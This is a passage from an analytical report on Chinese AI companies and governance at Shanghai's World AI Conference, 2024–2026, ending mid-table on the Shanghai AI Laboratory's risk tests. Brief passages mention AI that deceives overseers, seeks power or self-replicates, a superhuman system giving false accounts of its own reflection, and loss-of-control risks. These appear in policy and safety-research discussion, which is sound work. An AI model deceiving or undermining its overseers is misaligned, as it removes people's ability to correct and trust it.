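Most of the larger companies agreed with Li, as they had the year before. Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, said that creating a large model was only the starting point and that the purpose was to get value from it in industry. Hu Shiwei, president of the AI company 4Paradigm, wanted to put AI into "hundreds of industries", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese developers vaunt their intelligence at technology exhibition* (2024). Ant Group was harder to place, because it evidently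 spoke of AGI when describing its research but of applications when describing its business. While Jing was promoting specialised agents, one of his vice-presidents, Xu Peng, told Wang that models able to handle sound, video and images natively were the "right path" to AGI.

Alex Zhou (Zhou Zhifeng), a managing partner at Qiming Venture Partners, said at another side event that 70 to 80 percent of the $22.4 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2023 had gone to companies that develop large models. He expected applications to receive a larger share soon because the cost of running models was falling. Although Qiming was an early investor in Jiang's company, StepFun, Zhou's forecast was closer to Li's position.

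### What Baidu and StepFun did next

Li kept his view of applications but gave up his view of open models. In September 2024 he told staff that open models had no advantage in efficiency or cost. He also said that the gap between models would widen, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). That is hard to reconcile with a campaign against competing on models, because if the gap is widening, falling behind on the model will eventually hurt the applications too.

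Within months, Baidu's chatbot lost its early lead in popularity to those of ByteDance and Moonshot AI. Then DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that drew attention around the world. By March 2025 Baidu had built R1 into its search engine, as Fortune (2025) noted, and had promised to open up Ernie from the end of June. It released ten versions of Ernie 4.5 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, which The Decoder, a technology news site, called a major reversal. Li said developers everywhere should be able to build powerful applications cheaply and without being tied to one supplier, though in 2024 his concern for applications had led him to recommend closed models.

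The episode is the best evidence against Li's 2024 position. A rival's model, which he might have counted among the wasteful hundred, improved Baidu's most important application. He could fairly reply that R1 mattered to Baidu only because Baidu had a search engine to put it in. In 2025 he still said that models and chips were "essentially meaningless" without applications, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. But Baidu was plainly not leaving models to others, since at the same event it announced a cluster of 30,000 of its own chips that could train several models with hundreds of billions of parameters at once. In an article that March, *紧抓AI智能体爆发元年机遇 推动新质生产力加快发展*, Li called for firm investment in model research. He also raised the ethics of AI and the disruption of jobs, and said that AI should assist human development.

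In February 2026, Baidu's Ernie team published the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, which describes a trillion-parameter model trained from the start on text, images, video and audio together. The model can interpret and generate all four, and it activates less than 3 percent of its parameters for each piece of input. It closely matches the model Jiang had described in Shanghai, including the merging of understanding and generation. But the report presents it as a foundation model for practical use, and much of it covers smaller versions that run on less hardware.

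In February 2025 StepFun's Jiang Daxin said that agents on phones, cars and other devices would be the main breakthrough in putting large models to use, according to Huanqiu's *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元*. He thought these agents depended on better models, particularly on multimodal ability and "slow thinking", meaning step-by-step reasoning. The company also released two multimodal models for anyone to use, one for video and one for speech. In May Jiang insisted that breakthroughs in models had to come before commercial success and that the path to AGI was clearer than ever, as Zhang (2025) reported for TMTPost. At a programmers' conference that September, StepFun product manager Bai Huancheng showed slides that still introduced the company as "an AGI start-up".

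The company's next notable model had about a fifth as many parameters as Step-2. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), by the StepFun team, describes a system with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active at a time. The team kept it under 200 billion so that it would fit in the memory of a high-end workstation, and designed it for agents, which have to work quickly through many steps. The team reports results on a par with leading American models of the time in mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Before its final stages of training, the model also beat a DeepSeek model about three times its size on a test of factual knowledge, where a larger model should have an advantage.

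None of this refutes the scaling laws, which concern data and computing power as well as size, and StepFun had trained the model on 17.2 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). Jiang could also argue that Step 3.5 Flash is not AGI, so it cannot show that AGI is possible below a trillion parameters. Still, the model makes that threshold look arbitrary. By 2026 StepFun was competing with a model much smaller than the trillion parameters it had called indispensable. Baidu had by then built a trillion-parameter model, despite having mocked the race for models.

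The two had converged on agents, as had much of the industry. In January 2026, leading figures from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu shared a stage and discussed a shift from chatbots to agents and from leaderboard scores to complex real-world tasks, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026).

Li claimed in May 2026 that, for the first time, an application rather than a model had made AI go viral, according to TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026* (2026). He proposed judging platforms by their "daily active agents" and expected the worldwide total to exceed 10 billion. He rejected token counts because they measure cost rather than value, but the same objection applies to the 500 million daily calls he had boasted of in 2024. His new measure has a similar weakness, since an agent can be active all day without achieving anything.

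In that speech, Li also described agents that would check their own results, correct their own errors and improve their own methods, and said they would then need much less human intervention. He presented this as progress, not as a safety matter. People who worry about loss of control would want to know who would notice if such an agent checked its own work incorrectly.

### SenseTime's claim to match GPT-4o

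On 5 July 2024, SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, introduced SenseNova 5.5 at the company's own forum. The model has 600 billion parameters, according to TMTPost's *SenseTime Unveils Upgraded SenseNova 5.5 Large Model, China's Answer to GPT-4o* (2024). SenseTime also presented SenseNova 5o, which takes in sound, text, images and video and replies in real time. OpenAI had shown GPT-4o doing the same less than two months earlier.

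SenseTime claimed that talking to SenseNova 5o was as good as talking to GPT-4o. It also made the much broader claim that SenseNova 5.5 matched GPT-4o on "multiple core indicators", according to its release (SenseTime, 2024). The release does not name the indicators or give scores for them. It reports a 30 percent improvement in overall performance, but over SenseTime's previous model. On stage, Xu showed figures comparing SenseNova with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, according to Shanghai Municipal Government.

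The claim about conversation rested on a live demonstration, which Liu Baodan's *SenseTime wants to create "Super Moment"* (2024) describes. SenseNova 5o read the strap of a staff member's badge and worked out that it was at the conference. It described a toy puppy in a SenseTime cap and summarised a page from a book opened at random. When a staff member drew a rabbit and then gave it a bigger smile, the model said the rabbit looked happier. The demonstration showed that the product worked and was quick. It did not establish parity, because SenseTime chose most of the tasks and a few successes on stage do not show how often a system fails. The Decoder's *SenseTime unveils SenseNova 5o, China's first real-time multimodal AI model* reported the comparison as the company's claim and noted how much the demonstration resembled OpenAI's.

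MiniMax, another developer at the conference, made a more modest claim. It put GPT-4's general accuracy at 60 to 70 percent and that of Chinese models like its own at close to 60. Its founder, Yan Junjie, was predicting that only five models would dominate the world market. The accuracy figures are vague too, but MiniMax had the same reasons as SenseTime to exaggerate and still placed itself slightly behind an older OpenAI model.

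SenseTime had investors to impress as well as customers. On 21 June, two weeks before the forum, it arranged to sell about 1.67 billion new shares at HK$1.20 each, 9.1 percent below the previous day's close of HK$1.32, according to its *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate* (2024). It expected to raise about HK$2 billion, mainly for computing infrastructure and for generative AI, including large models. On the day it announced the sale, it also said that version 5.5 would appear at the conference, according to Caixin's *SenseTime plans to raise HKD 2 billion* (2024). Its shares had risen sharply in April after it claimed that version 5.0 surpassed GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. By mid-July they had doubled in three months.

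Analysts from the broker Haitong International attended the forum and then published *商汤科技(0020.HK):日日新5.5对标GPT-4O* (2024), which repeated the claim of parity with GPT-4o and kept a target price of HK$1.50. They reasoned that the gap between China and the United States was closing because SenseTime had needed more than five months to match GPT-4 Turbo but less than two to match GPT-4o. That reasoning holds only if SenseTime had caught up both times, and the analysts relied largely on the company's own account as evidence that it had. The only outside ranking they cited was of an early version of SenseTime's next model, among models with fewer than 12 billion parameters.

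SenseTime had just sold shares to pay for large models, so it had a strong reason to show that its models were among the best. That doesn't prove Xu shaped his claims to support the share price. He was openly cautious about the industry, saying that AI was still far from its "super moment" and had not yet changed most industries deeply. SenseTime was also trying to attract developers. OpenAI was about to restrict access from mainland China, and SenseTime offered business customers 50 million free tokens and help with the move if they switched.

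SenseTime's written release does not mention safety. It uses "controllable", a word from the official *anquan* formula, once, to describe a tool that animates a person's face from a photograph. Xu may have said more on stage.

SenseTime sold shares several times to raise money. In December 2024, it announced a sale at HK$1.50 a share to raise more than HK$2.8 billion, according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime Seeks Over USD359 Million From Second Share Sale in Six Months*. It sold more at the same price in July 2025, the month of the next conference. Bamboo Works' *SenseTime raises $318 million in share placement at 6.25% discount* reports that the company set aside 30 percent of that money for generative AI and 20 percent for new fields, including robots. A few days later in Shanghai, Xu launched Wuneng, a platform that enables robots to give slide presentations, answer questions and make precise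 movements, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng* (2025).

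## The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Action Plan of 2025

On 4 July 2024, the city of Shanghai released a declaration on global AI governance. A year later, the conference published a longer action plan on the same subject. Neither text mentions AGI or binds companies, but the action plan contains several proposals on safety testing that would change how companies work if governments adopted them.

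### What the Declaration promises

Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech in 2024. The law firm Akin reports in *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024) that he wanted countries to do research together, let data cross borders, trade equipment freely and keep supply chains stable. He also wanted an "open, fair and non-discriminatory" environment for AI. American export controls on chips were in force, so free trade in equipment would have suited China very well.

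The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance came out the same day. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, describes it as a way to extend and carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. The English text, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has five parts. The first and longest is about development. Its goals include using AI in health care, education, transport and farming, and speeding up its use first in manufacturing, logistics and mining. The only sentence on employment is a promise to "closely watch and mitigate" the effect of AI on jobs and to improve the work that people do with it, with no explanation of how.

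The Shanghai Declaration calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries", a fair distribution of AI infrastructure and no technical barriers. It also states that anyone who supplies AI abroad should obey the receiving country's laws and respect its social system, religious traditions and values. The second provision is one of the few that a company could clearly break. It would oblige a Chinese exporter to adapt its chatbot to local law, but it also supports China's insistence that models on sale in China follow Chinese content rules.

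The part on safety begins with data security and privacy, then covers AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, protection against hacking, and joint action against disinformation and against criminals and terrorists who use AI. This is *anquan* in its broad sense, and most of these measures would apply equally to an ordinary online business. One clause goes further by encouraging each country to set up a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and another by making "human decision-making and supervision" the basis of AI governance. The document does not mention loss of control or the use of AI to help make biological weapons.

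The declaration and the action plan describe the United Nations as the "main channel" for AI governance and ask for a stronger voice for developing countries. They also call on governments to share their methods of testing, certifying and regulating AI, and to consult the public through surveys and hearings.

### The 13 proposals of the Action Plan

The conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The table compares its 13 points (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025) with the closest clauses of the Declaration. "Implied" in the last column marks points whose sentences all begin with "we need to" or a similar phrase, although companies would have to do much of the work.

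| Point | Action Plan, 2025 | Nearest clause in the Declaration, 2024 | Role for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build digital infrastructure faster and spread the use of AI | Use of AI in many fields | Take part, along with governments and others |
| 2 | International research platforms, fewer technology barriers | Shared research resources, no technical barriers | None stated |
| 3 | AI in industry, farming, health care, self-driving and smart cities | AI in manufacturing, logistics and mining | Implied |
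| 4 | Clean power, data centres and a common standard for computing power, with help for poorer countries | Fair distribution of infrastructure | Implied |
| 5 | Cross-border open-source communities with safety guidelines | None | Implied: share technical documentation |
| 6 | Lawful, free flow of data and shared datasets | Much the same | Implied |
| 7 | Standards for the energy and water that AI uses | None, only the use of AI to manage energy | Implied: build more efficient systems |
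| 8 | Technical standards through international bodies | Sharing of technologies and standards | Help to write and revise standards faster |
| 9 | Governments lead in using AI and regularly assess its safety | None | Implied: supply systems that pass |
| 10 | Risk testing, emergency response, interpretability and traceability | Testing by risk level, traceable AI | Implied |
| 11 | Carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact and support its two new AI bodies | UN as main channel | None stated |
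| 12 | Joint laboratories, training and mutual recognition of safety assessments for developing countries | Training, more voice for developing countries | Implied |
| 13 | Platforms where governments, researchers and companies meet | Roles for companies and the public in governance | Talk to foreign companies and cooperate on ethics and safety |

The 2025 Action Plan omits the 2024 Declaration's promise on jobs and its passages on disinformation, terrorism and public consultation. Its main additions are coverage of open source and the resources that AI consumes, and a more technical approach to safety.

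Point 10 contains most of the safety provisions. It calls for timely risk assessment and a system for testing AI, with stricter handling of riskier kinds. It also calls for more investment in research on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, so that people can explain the model's output, but it doesn't specify an amount or a funder. To prevent misuse, it proposes a way to trace how people use AI services.

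Point 10 also calls for "threat information sharing and emergency response mechanisms", in the translation from Geopolitechs (2025), which is clearer than the official English. For example, a company that found criminals using its model to write malicious code would tell other developers and the authorities, so that they could look for the same pattern. Companies may hesitate to do this because such a report reveals a weakness in their product to rivals and regulators, and the plan offers them no protection in return.

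The open-source provision, point 5, calls for "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities" and a system for checking that they comply. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, so useful guidelines would have to cover what they test before publishing the weights. Point 5 does not discuss such testing and is mostly about making AI cheaper and easier to obtain. A separate initiative on open-source cooperation, launched alongside the plan, had a similar emphasis. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes it as a way to bridge digital divides while respecting intellectual property.

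Concordia AI counts mutually recognised safety testing among the plan's safety provisions, but the clause is in point 12, on capacity building. It is listed between joint laboratories and training courses as one of several ways leading AI countries might help developing ones. The clause also differs between the two English versions. The official version has the phrase "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which suggests a shared forum where countries accept each other's assessments. In the Geopolitechs version, countries recognise each other's testing platforms, so each would keep its own.

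### Why neither text binds a company

The Declaration makes its promises as "we" but never identifies who that is. Thome refers to its "signatories", but the published text does not list them. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reports that the city released the Declaration, and that officials presented the release as part of Shanghai's effort to become a leading centre of AI.

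The Action Plan is no clearer about who is responsible for it. In *A new paradigm*, a favourable commentary for a state newspaper, Liu (2025) attributes it to "China and global partners", but the plan does not name the partners. Concordia AI points out that the plan appeared under the conference's name rather than directly under the central government's, and that no government body has publicly taken charge of carrying it out. The foreign ministry does back the plan politically. It published the text, and its AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, said in July 2026 that China had "advanced the implementation" of the plan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press Conference*, 2026).

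Neither the Shanghai Declaration nor the Action Plan places a legal duty on companies, because neither is a law, a regulator's order or a contract. They set no deadlines or penalties, and no company signed them, though companies have signed the separate safety commitments that CAICT runs. Even if foreign governments had signed the Action Plan, they would have had to write it into their own laws before it bound any company.

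The texts may still affect companies indirectly. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that officials at the conference use careful language to signal policy, and that companies interpret this language and may benefit from following it. A developer that reads about tiered risk testing in 2025 might reasonably start preparing for a rule on it, but would have to guess what the rule will require.

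### What mutual recognition would take

A Chinese company whose model has been tested by a laboratory in Shanghai might want to sell it in Indonesia without repeating the tests. The clause in point 12 would help only if both the company and the Indonesian regulator did several things that the plan leaves out.

The company would first have to freeze the version under test, because a later update could invalidate the result. It would also have to give the laboratory a version without filters, and enough time to test it thoroughly. Testing a chatbot with its filters on shows how well the filters work, but not what the model could do for someone who gets past them. The company would have to submit the model for testing again after a major update, and report any problems that arose in use to both countries.

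The laboratory and the regulator would then need the same way of measuring. Imagine that a model gives real help with a dangerous request 2 percent of the time. If a tester can try *k* times, and each try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

This is 2 percent with one try and about 18 percent with ten. If one laboratory allowed one try and another allowed ten, both could report correct results for the same model and still seem to contradict each other. The two countries would therefore have to agree on the questions, the number of tries and what counts as help. They would also have to keep some of the questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

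The Indonesian regulator would need the legal power to accept a foreign report and some grounds for trusting whoever wrote it. To build that trust, the two governments could inspect each other's laboratories and have both test the same model to see if the results agree. They would also have to decide whether to recognise only the measurements or the verdict as well. Indonesia could accept the Shanghai laboratory's measurements but apply its own pass mark, which would avoid paying for a second test and leave the decision in Indonesian hands. Accepting the verdict would mean accepting China's idea of a safe model, and Chinese tests focus heavily on political content. Accepting only the measurements looks much more realistic, and it fits better with the plan's principle of respect for national sovereignty.

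China would have trouble supplying the laboratory. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, consider the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of advanced models. But they see little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically influence a regulator's approval. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. The internet regulator has power over what companies release, but it is concerned mainly with content. China would have to combine regulatory power with technical skill before another country could rely on its tests for dangerous abilities.

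The United States has a similar gap. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may, but need not, give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The order does not specify what officials should test. Five leading American developers have separate agreements with a government testing centre, and it is unclear whether these will be linked to the access under the order.

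Shared testing still has some support. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai in 2026 brought up, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers at a session there on AGI cooperation argued that countries do not need common laws if they have common terms and procedures. Graylin and colleagues cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies as a precedent. Graylin thinks proposals about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons have the best chance of success because Chinese regulators and companies pay little attention to loss of control, though he says they also pay fairly little attention to those weapons.

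### From Li Qiang's proposal to 29 founding members

At the opening of the 2025 conference, Li Qiang said that people must harness and control AI however it develops, and that AI should be a public good for the whole world. He then proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, now usually called WAICO, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. His full speech has not been published, so the official summary is the main evidence for what he intended. According to a short announcement in the official media, the organisation would aim to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance.

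The proposal was still little more than an idea. During the conference, at a meeting of ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited governments to help with the initial design. Concordia AI noted that China had given no timetable. According to Tanner and colleagues, Xi took up the proposal that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting.

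Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia a deputy head of the presidential staff. António Guterres attended and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

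No major Western democracy joined. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries among the founders. African countries therefore make up about a third of the members, which is hard to reconcile with the view of speakers at a Brookings Institution dialogue a week later that few were taking part. The speakers may have meant that many African countries stayed out, or that few sent senior ministers.

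A country can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan, whose president praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO, had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks earlier. Governments with no frontier AI developers of their own have good reason to accept offers from both sides.

The founding agreement gives WAICO a legal basis that the Declaration and the Action Plan lacked. But it creates duties only for states, and its published aims are general. WAICO is supposed to promote cooperation and governance and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". In August 2026 Thome wrote that little was known about the organisation, and Graylin and colleagues were still waiting for its first substantial programme of work.

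### The government initiatives of 2026

Chinese ministries and regulators issued several documents in their own names around the 2026 conference. On 17 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, and other departments released a plan for AI cooperation and development. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives, which cover data, computing power, open source, applications, training, standards, safety governance and AI for the common good. The plan came with ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that it encourages countries to build international open-source communities together, much as point 5 of the 2025 plan did.

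The plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". If so, safety is a small part of the list. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) summarizes the safety initiative as advocating open platforms to share best practices and promote international cooperation, which is nearly word for word the last sentence of point 10 in the 2025 Action Plan. The summary does not mention the testing system, emergency response or interpretability research in the rest of that point, though the full initiative may include them.

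The internet regulator and other bodies issued a non-binding initiative on AI agents the same day. Agents made by different companies have trouble working together, and the regulator wants countries to agree on how agents identify themselves, connect and communicate. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) reports that the initiative includes shared infrastructure that does not tie users to one company, and safeguards for the design, deployment and operation of agents. Yang's *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents* (2026) reports that the regulator and two other government bodies had issued guidelines on agents inside China two months earlier.

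Identification is the part most clearly useful for safety. If one company's agent orders goods from another's and something goes wrong, investigators need to know whose agent it was and who can switch it off. That would require developers to give each agent an identity that others can check, and operators to keep records. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) says the regulator wants companies and open-source communities to take part. Companies may well be more interested in this than in safety testing, because common connections would help them reach new customers. The largest platforms have less to gain, since they profit from keeping users inside their own systems.

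The industry ministry guided a third document, on AI ethics. It calls for countries to sort risks into tiers and apply ethical rules throughout an AI system's life, as their circumstances allow, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

The closest step to mutual recognition came outside the conference. Earlier that month, at a summit of the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva, CAICT called on organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating foundation models. CAICT cannot grant recognition on China's behalf. But the Indonesian example depends first on shared questions and methods, which specialists can develop before governments agree on anything else.

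### A bid for influence or a basis for safety

Many foreign analysts read these documents as a bid for influence. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI technology. These countries cannot easily afford the best American models and are wary of institutions whose rules they did not write. China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not done especially well, and Schaefer wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced by this one. MLex's *China unveils global AI plan to expand development, governance roles* (2026) also links the development plan to China's competition with the United States.

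The texts offer considerable support for this reading. Most of the 13 points in the Action Plan are about spreading AI, and even safety testing appears partly as a form of aid. Two days before the Action Plan's release, the White House had published an AI plan that stressed American leadership in setting standards. China's plan instead centred on the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes. China has also delivered more on development than on safety. In 2025 it presented MAZU, a warning system for natural disasters, and in 2026 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited it as an example of a project that could bring results soon.

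However, developing countries want this kind of help. In written submissions before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A Chinese plan that led with catastrophic risk might have attracted less support. China could also want influence and still be sincere about testing. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in DigiChina's collection that China now has more reason to take safety seriously, because its models are near the frontier and foreign customers will want reassurance.

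Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's work could still fit with the UN's. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and take part in the technical work on evaluation. His argument is persuasive on testing, because a government can check a shared set of tests for itself and use it without trusting China's motives. It is weaker on the broader safety promises. Participants in the Brookings dialogue described WAICO as more an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments, and thought China had done more for developing countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Companies make those releases and can stop whenever they choose.

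## Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law for balancing capability and safety

The 2025 Action Plan calls for stricter handling of riskier AI but offers no way to measure the risk. At the 2024 conference, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a rule he called the "45-degree law", under which developers should make AI safer as fast as they make it more capable. His laboratory has since written a risk framework based on the idea and tested about 30 models from other developers.

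### The line and its thresholds

Zhou presented the law on 5 July 2024, in closing remarks at a forum on frontier safety, according to its host, Concordia AI. He expected the danger from malicious use, social disruption and loss of control to grow as technology approached what he called "SuperAI". He wanted developers to share safety technology and to balance their investment in capability and safety. Wang Yingchun, deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, told the same forum that capability and safety should advance at a ratio of roughly one to one.

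Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou set out the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* in December 2024. They draw a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. A developer who improves both at the same rate moves up a 45-degree line. They accept some deviation from the line, but they place current AI far below it and call it "crippled", because developers mostly add safeguards after someone has found a fault, and each safeguard covers only a narrow range of attacks.

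The red lines are in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues take them from a statement by an international group of scientists, who named five dangers: AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. A yellow line serves as an earlier warning. Models that cross it need much stronger evidence of safety than the basic testing required before that point. This resembles the policies of companies such as Anthropic, which promise more safeguards as their models gain dangerous abilities.

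### A worked example and the missing unit

Suppose a developer measures capability as the percentage of difficult tasks a model completes, and safety as the percentage of hostile requests it refuses. The first version scores 60 on both, so it is on the line. The second scores 80 for capability (C) and 65 for safety (S). Its distance below the line is

C − S = 80 − 65 = 15

Between the two versions, capability rose by 20 points and safety by 5, so the developer moved at an angle of about 14 degrees instead of 45. If the yellow line were set at a gap of 10 points and the red line at 30, the new model would be in the yellow zone. The developer would have to test it more thoroughly and improve its safety before making it more capable.

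Suppose the developer then switches to an easier set of hostile requests, and the same model refuses 90 percent of them. The model is now above the line, although it has not changed. This can happen without cheating, because there is no correct set of hostile requests to match a given set of difficult tasks. The angle depends on the scales used, just as a child who gains one kilogram for every centimetre of height grows at 45 degrees on a graph in kilograms but at a different angle on the same graph in pounds.

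The value of a one-point gain in safety also depends on the starting score, but every point counts equally on the graph. Raising the refusal rate from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of hostile requests that succeed, while raising it from 60 to 61 percent cuts that number by only a fortieth.

Money would provide a common unit for comparing capability and safety. At the 2024 forum, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of Baidu, suggested devoting 10 percent of AI research and development effort to safety, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported a third. A one-to-one ratio would mean half, more than either figure. But spending only measures effort, and a company could put half its budget into safety research that doesn't work. Wang also seems to have been talking about progress rather than budgets.

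### From a line to levels

Yang and colleagues sort safety methods into three layers rather than defining a unit for either axis. They adapted the layers from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from noticing patterns to predicting the effect of an action to imagining what would have happened otherwise. In the lowest layer, developers train a model on examples that reflect human values. In the middle layer, people can inspect and correct the model, for instance by giving it feedback or changing its internal workings to see what happens. In the top layer, the model reflects on its own decisions and on what a different choice would have led to.

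The paper combines these layers with five levels of trustworthiness, and reliance on the top layer grows with each level.

| Level in the 2024 paper | What the AI must do reliably |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Gather and interpret data accurately |
| 2. Reasoning | Reason in steps that people can follow and check |
| 3. Decision-making | Act in the physical world in ways that people can understand, monitor and stop |
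| 4. Autonomy | Correct and restrain itself while working alone |
| 5. Collaboration | Work openly with people and other AI systems under clear rules |

Yang and colleagues placed most language models of the time at level 1. They put OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at level 2, because it did some checking against safety policies as it reasoned.

At the 2025 conference Zhou proposed a different scale, which classifies AGI from L1 to L5 and attaches safety standards to the levels. Concordia AI gives the example of L4, which Zhou called "Architect", a system that can outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields. Zhou said that it should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe, presumably meaning that it should examine its own behaviour and keep correcting it as it develops, much like the top layer in the 2024 paper. The two scales are not interchangeable, because Level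 4 of the older one is about how far people can trust a system that works alone, while L4 starts from how a system's abilities compare with those of experts.

L4 doesn't require a common unit for capability and safety, because it measures capability against human experts and treats safety as a property the system must have. But someone still has to check that the system has that property, and few people would be qualified to do so at L4. A system that outperforms nearly every expert might also give a convincing but false account of its own reflections. The 2024 paper partly allows for this by proposing external safeguards as well as built-in ones.

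### SafeWork and the risk framework

Zhou announced SafeWork, the laboratory's practical safety programme, at the 2025 science plenary, where he also held a public conversation with Geoffrey Hinton. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) lists seven areas in which the laboratory presented new work, including robotics, computing and "security technology architectures".

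SafeWork has four parts, according to Concordia AI:

- SafeWork-F1 is a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models.
- SafeWork-V1 explores formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The laboratory applies it to code that AI agents write.
- SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models that handle images as well as text.
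- SafeWork-R1 is a reasoning model of that kind, which the laboratory trained with rewards for safe behaviour. Its developers say that it has learned to reason about safety for itself.

SafeWork-R1 is the closest to what Zhou asked for in 2024, a model whose safety comes partly from its own reflection. SafeWork-V1 is narrower than its subtitle, "Towards Formally Verifiable AI", might suggest. A proof that an agent's code is correct does not establish what else the agent might do.

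The laboratory wrote the F1 framework with Concordia AI, which has called it China's first comprehensive framework of its kind. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the risks into four groups. *Misuse* involves a malicious person, while *accidents* come from human error or a model's misjudgement in places such as power grids and other critical infrastructure. *Loss of control* can be active, when a system undermines its overseers, or passive, when people gradually stop overseeing it. *Systemic* risks arise when AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt.

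The framework is guidance that developers can ignore. In November 2026 one developer, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), helped write a related document. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models, so it has a direct interest in the recommendations of such a framework.

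### How the laboratory tested 18 models

The framework came with a long technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025). It tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests covered seven risks from three of the framework's four groups, leaving out the fourth, accidents.

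For each risk, the laboratory considered where a system would run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to one. These lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green model as usual and continue to monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red model, the developer must suspend release, further development or both until it has reduced the risk.

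This addresses the missing unit better than the graph does, because the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons can each use their own tests. No model crossed a red line, but the results below the red lines were mixed. The table compares these results with those in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later version completed in February 2026.

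| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
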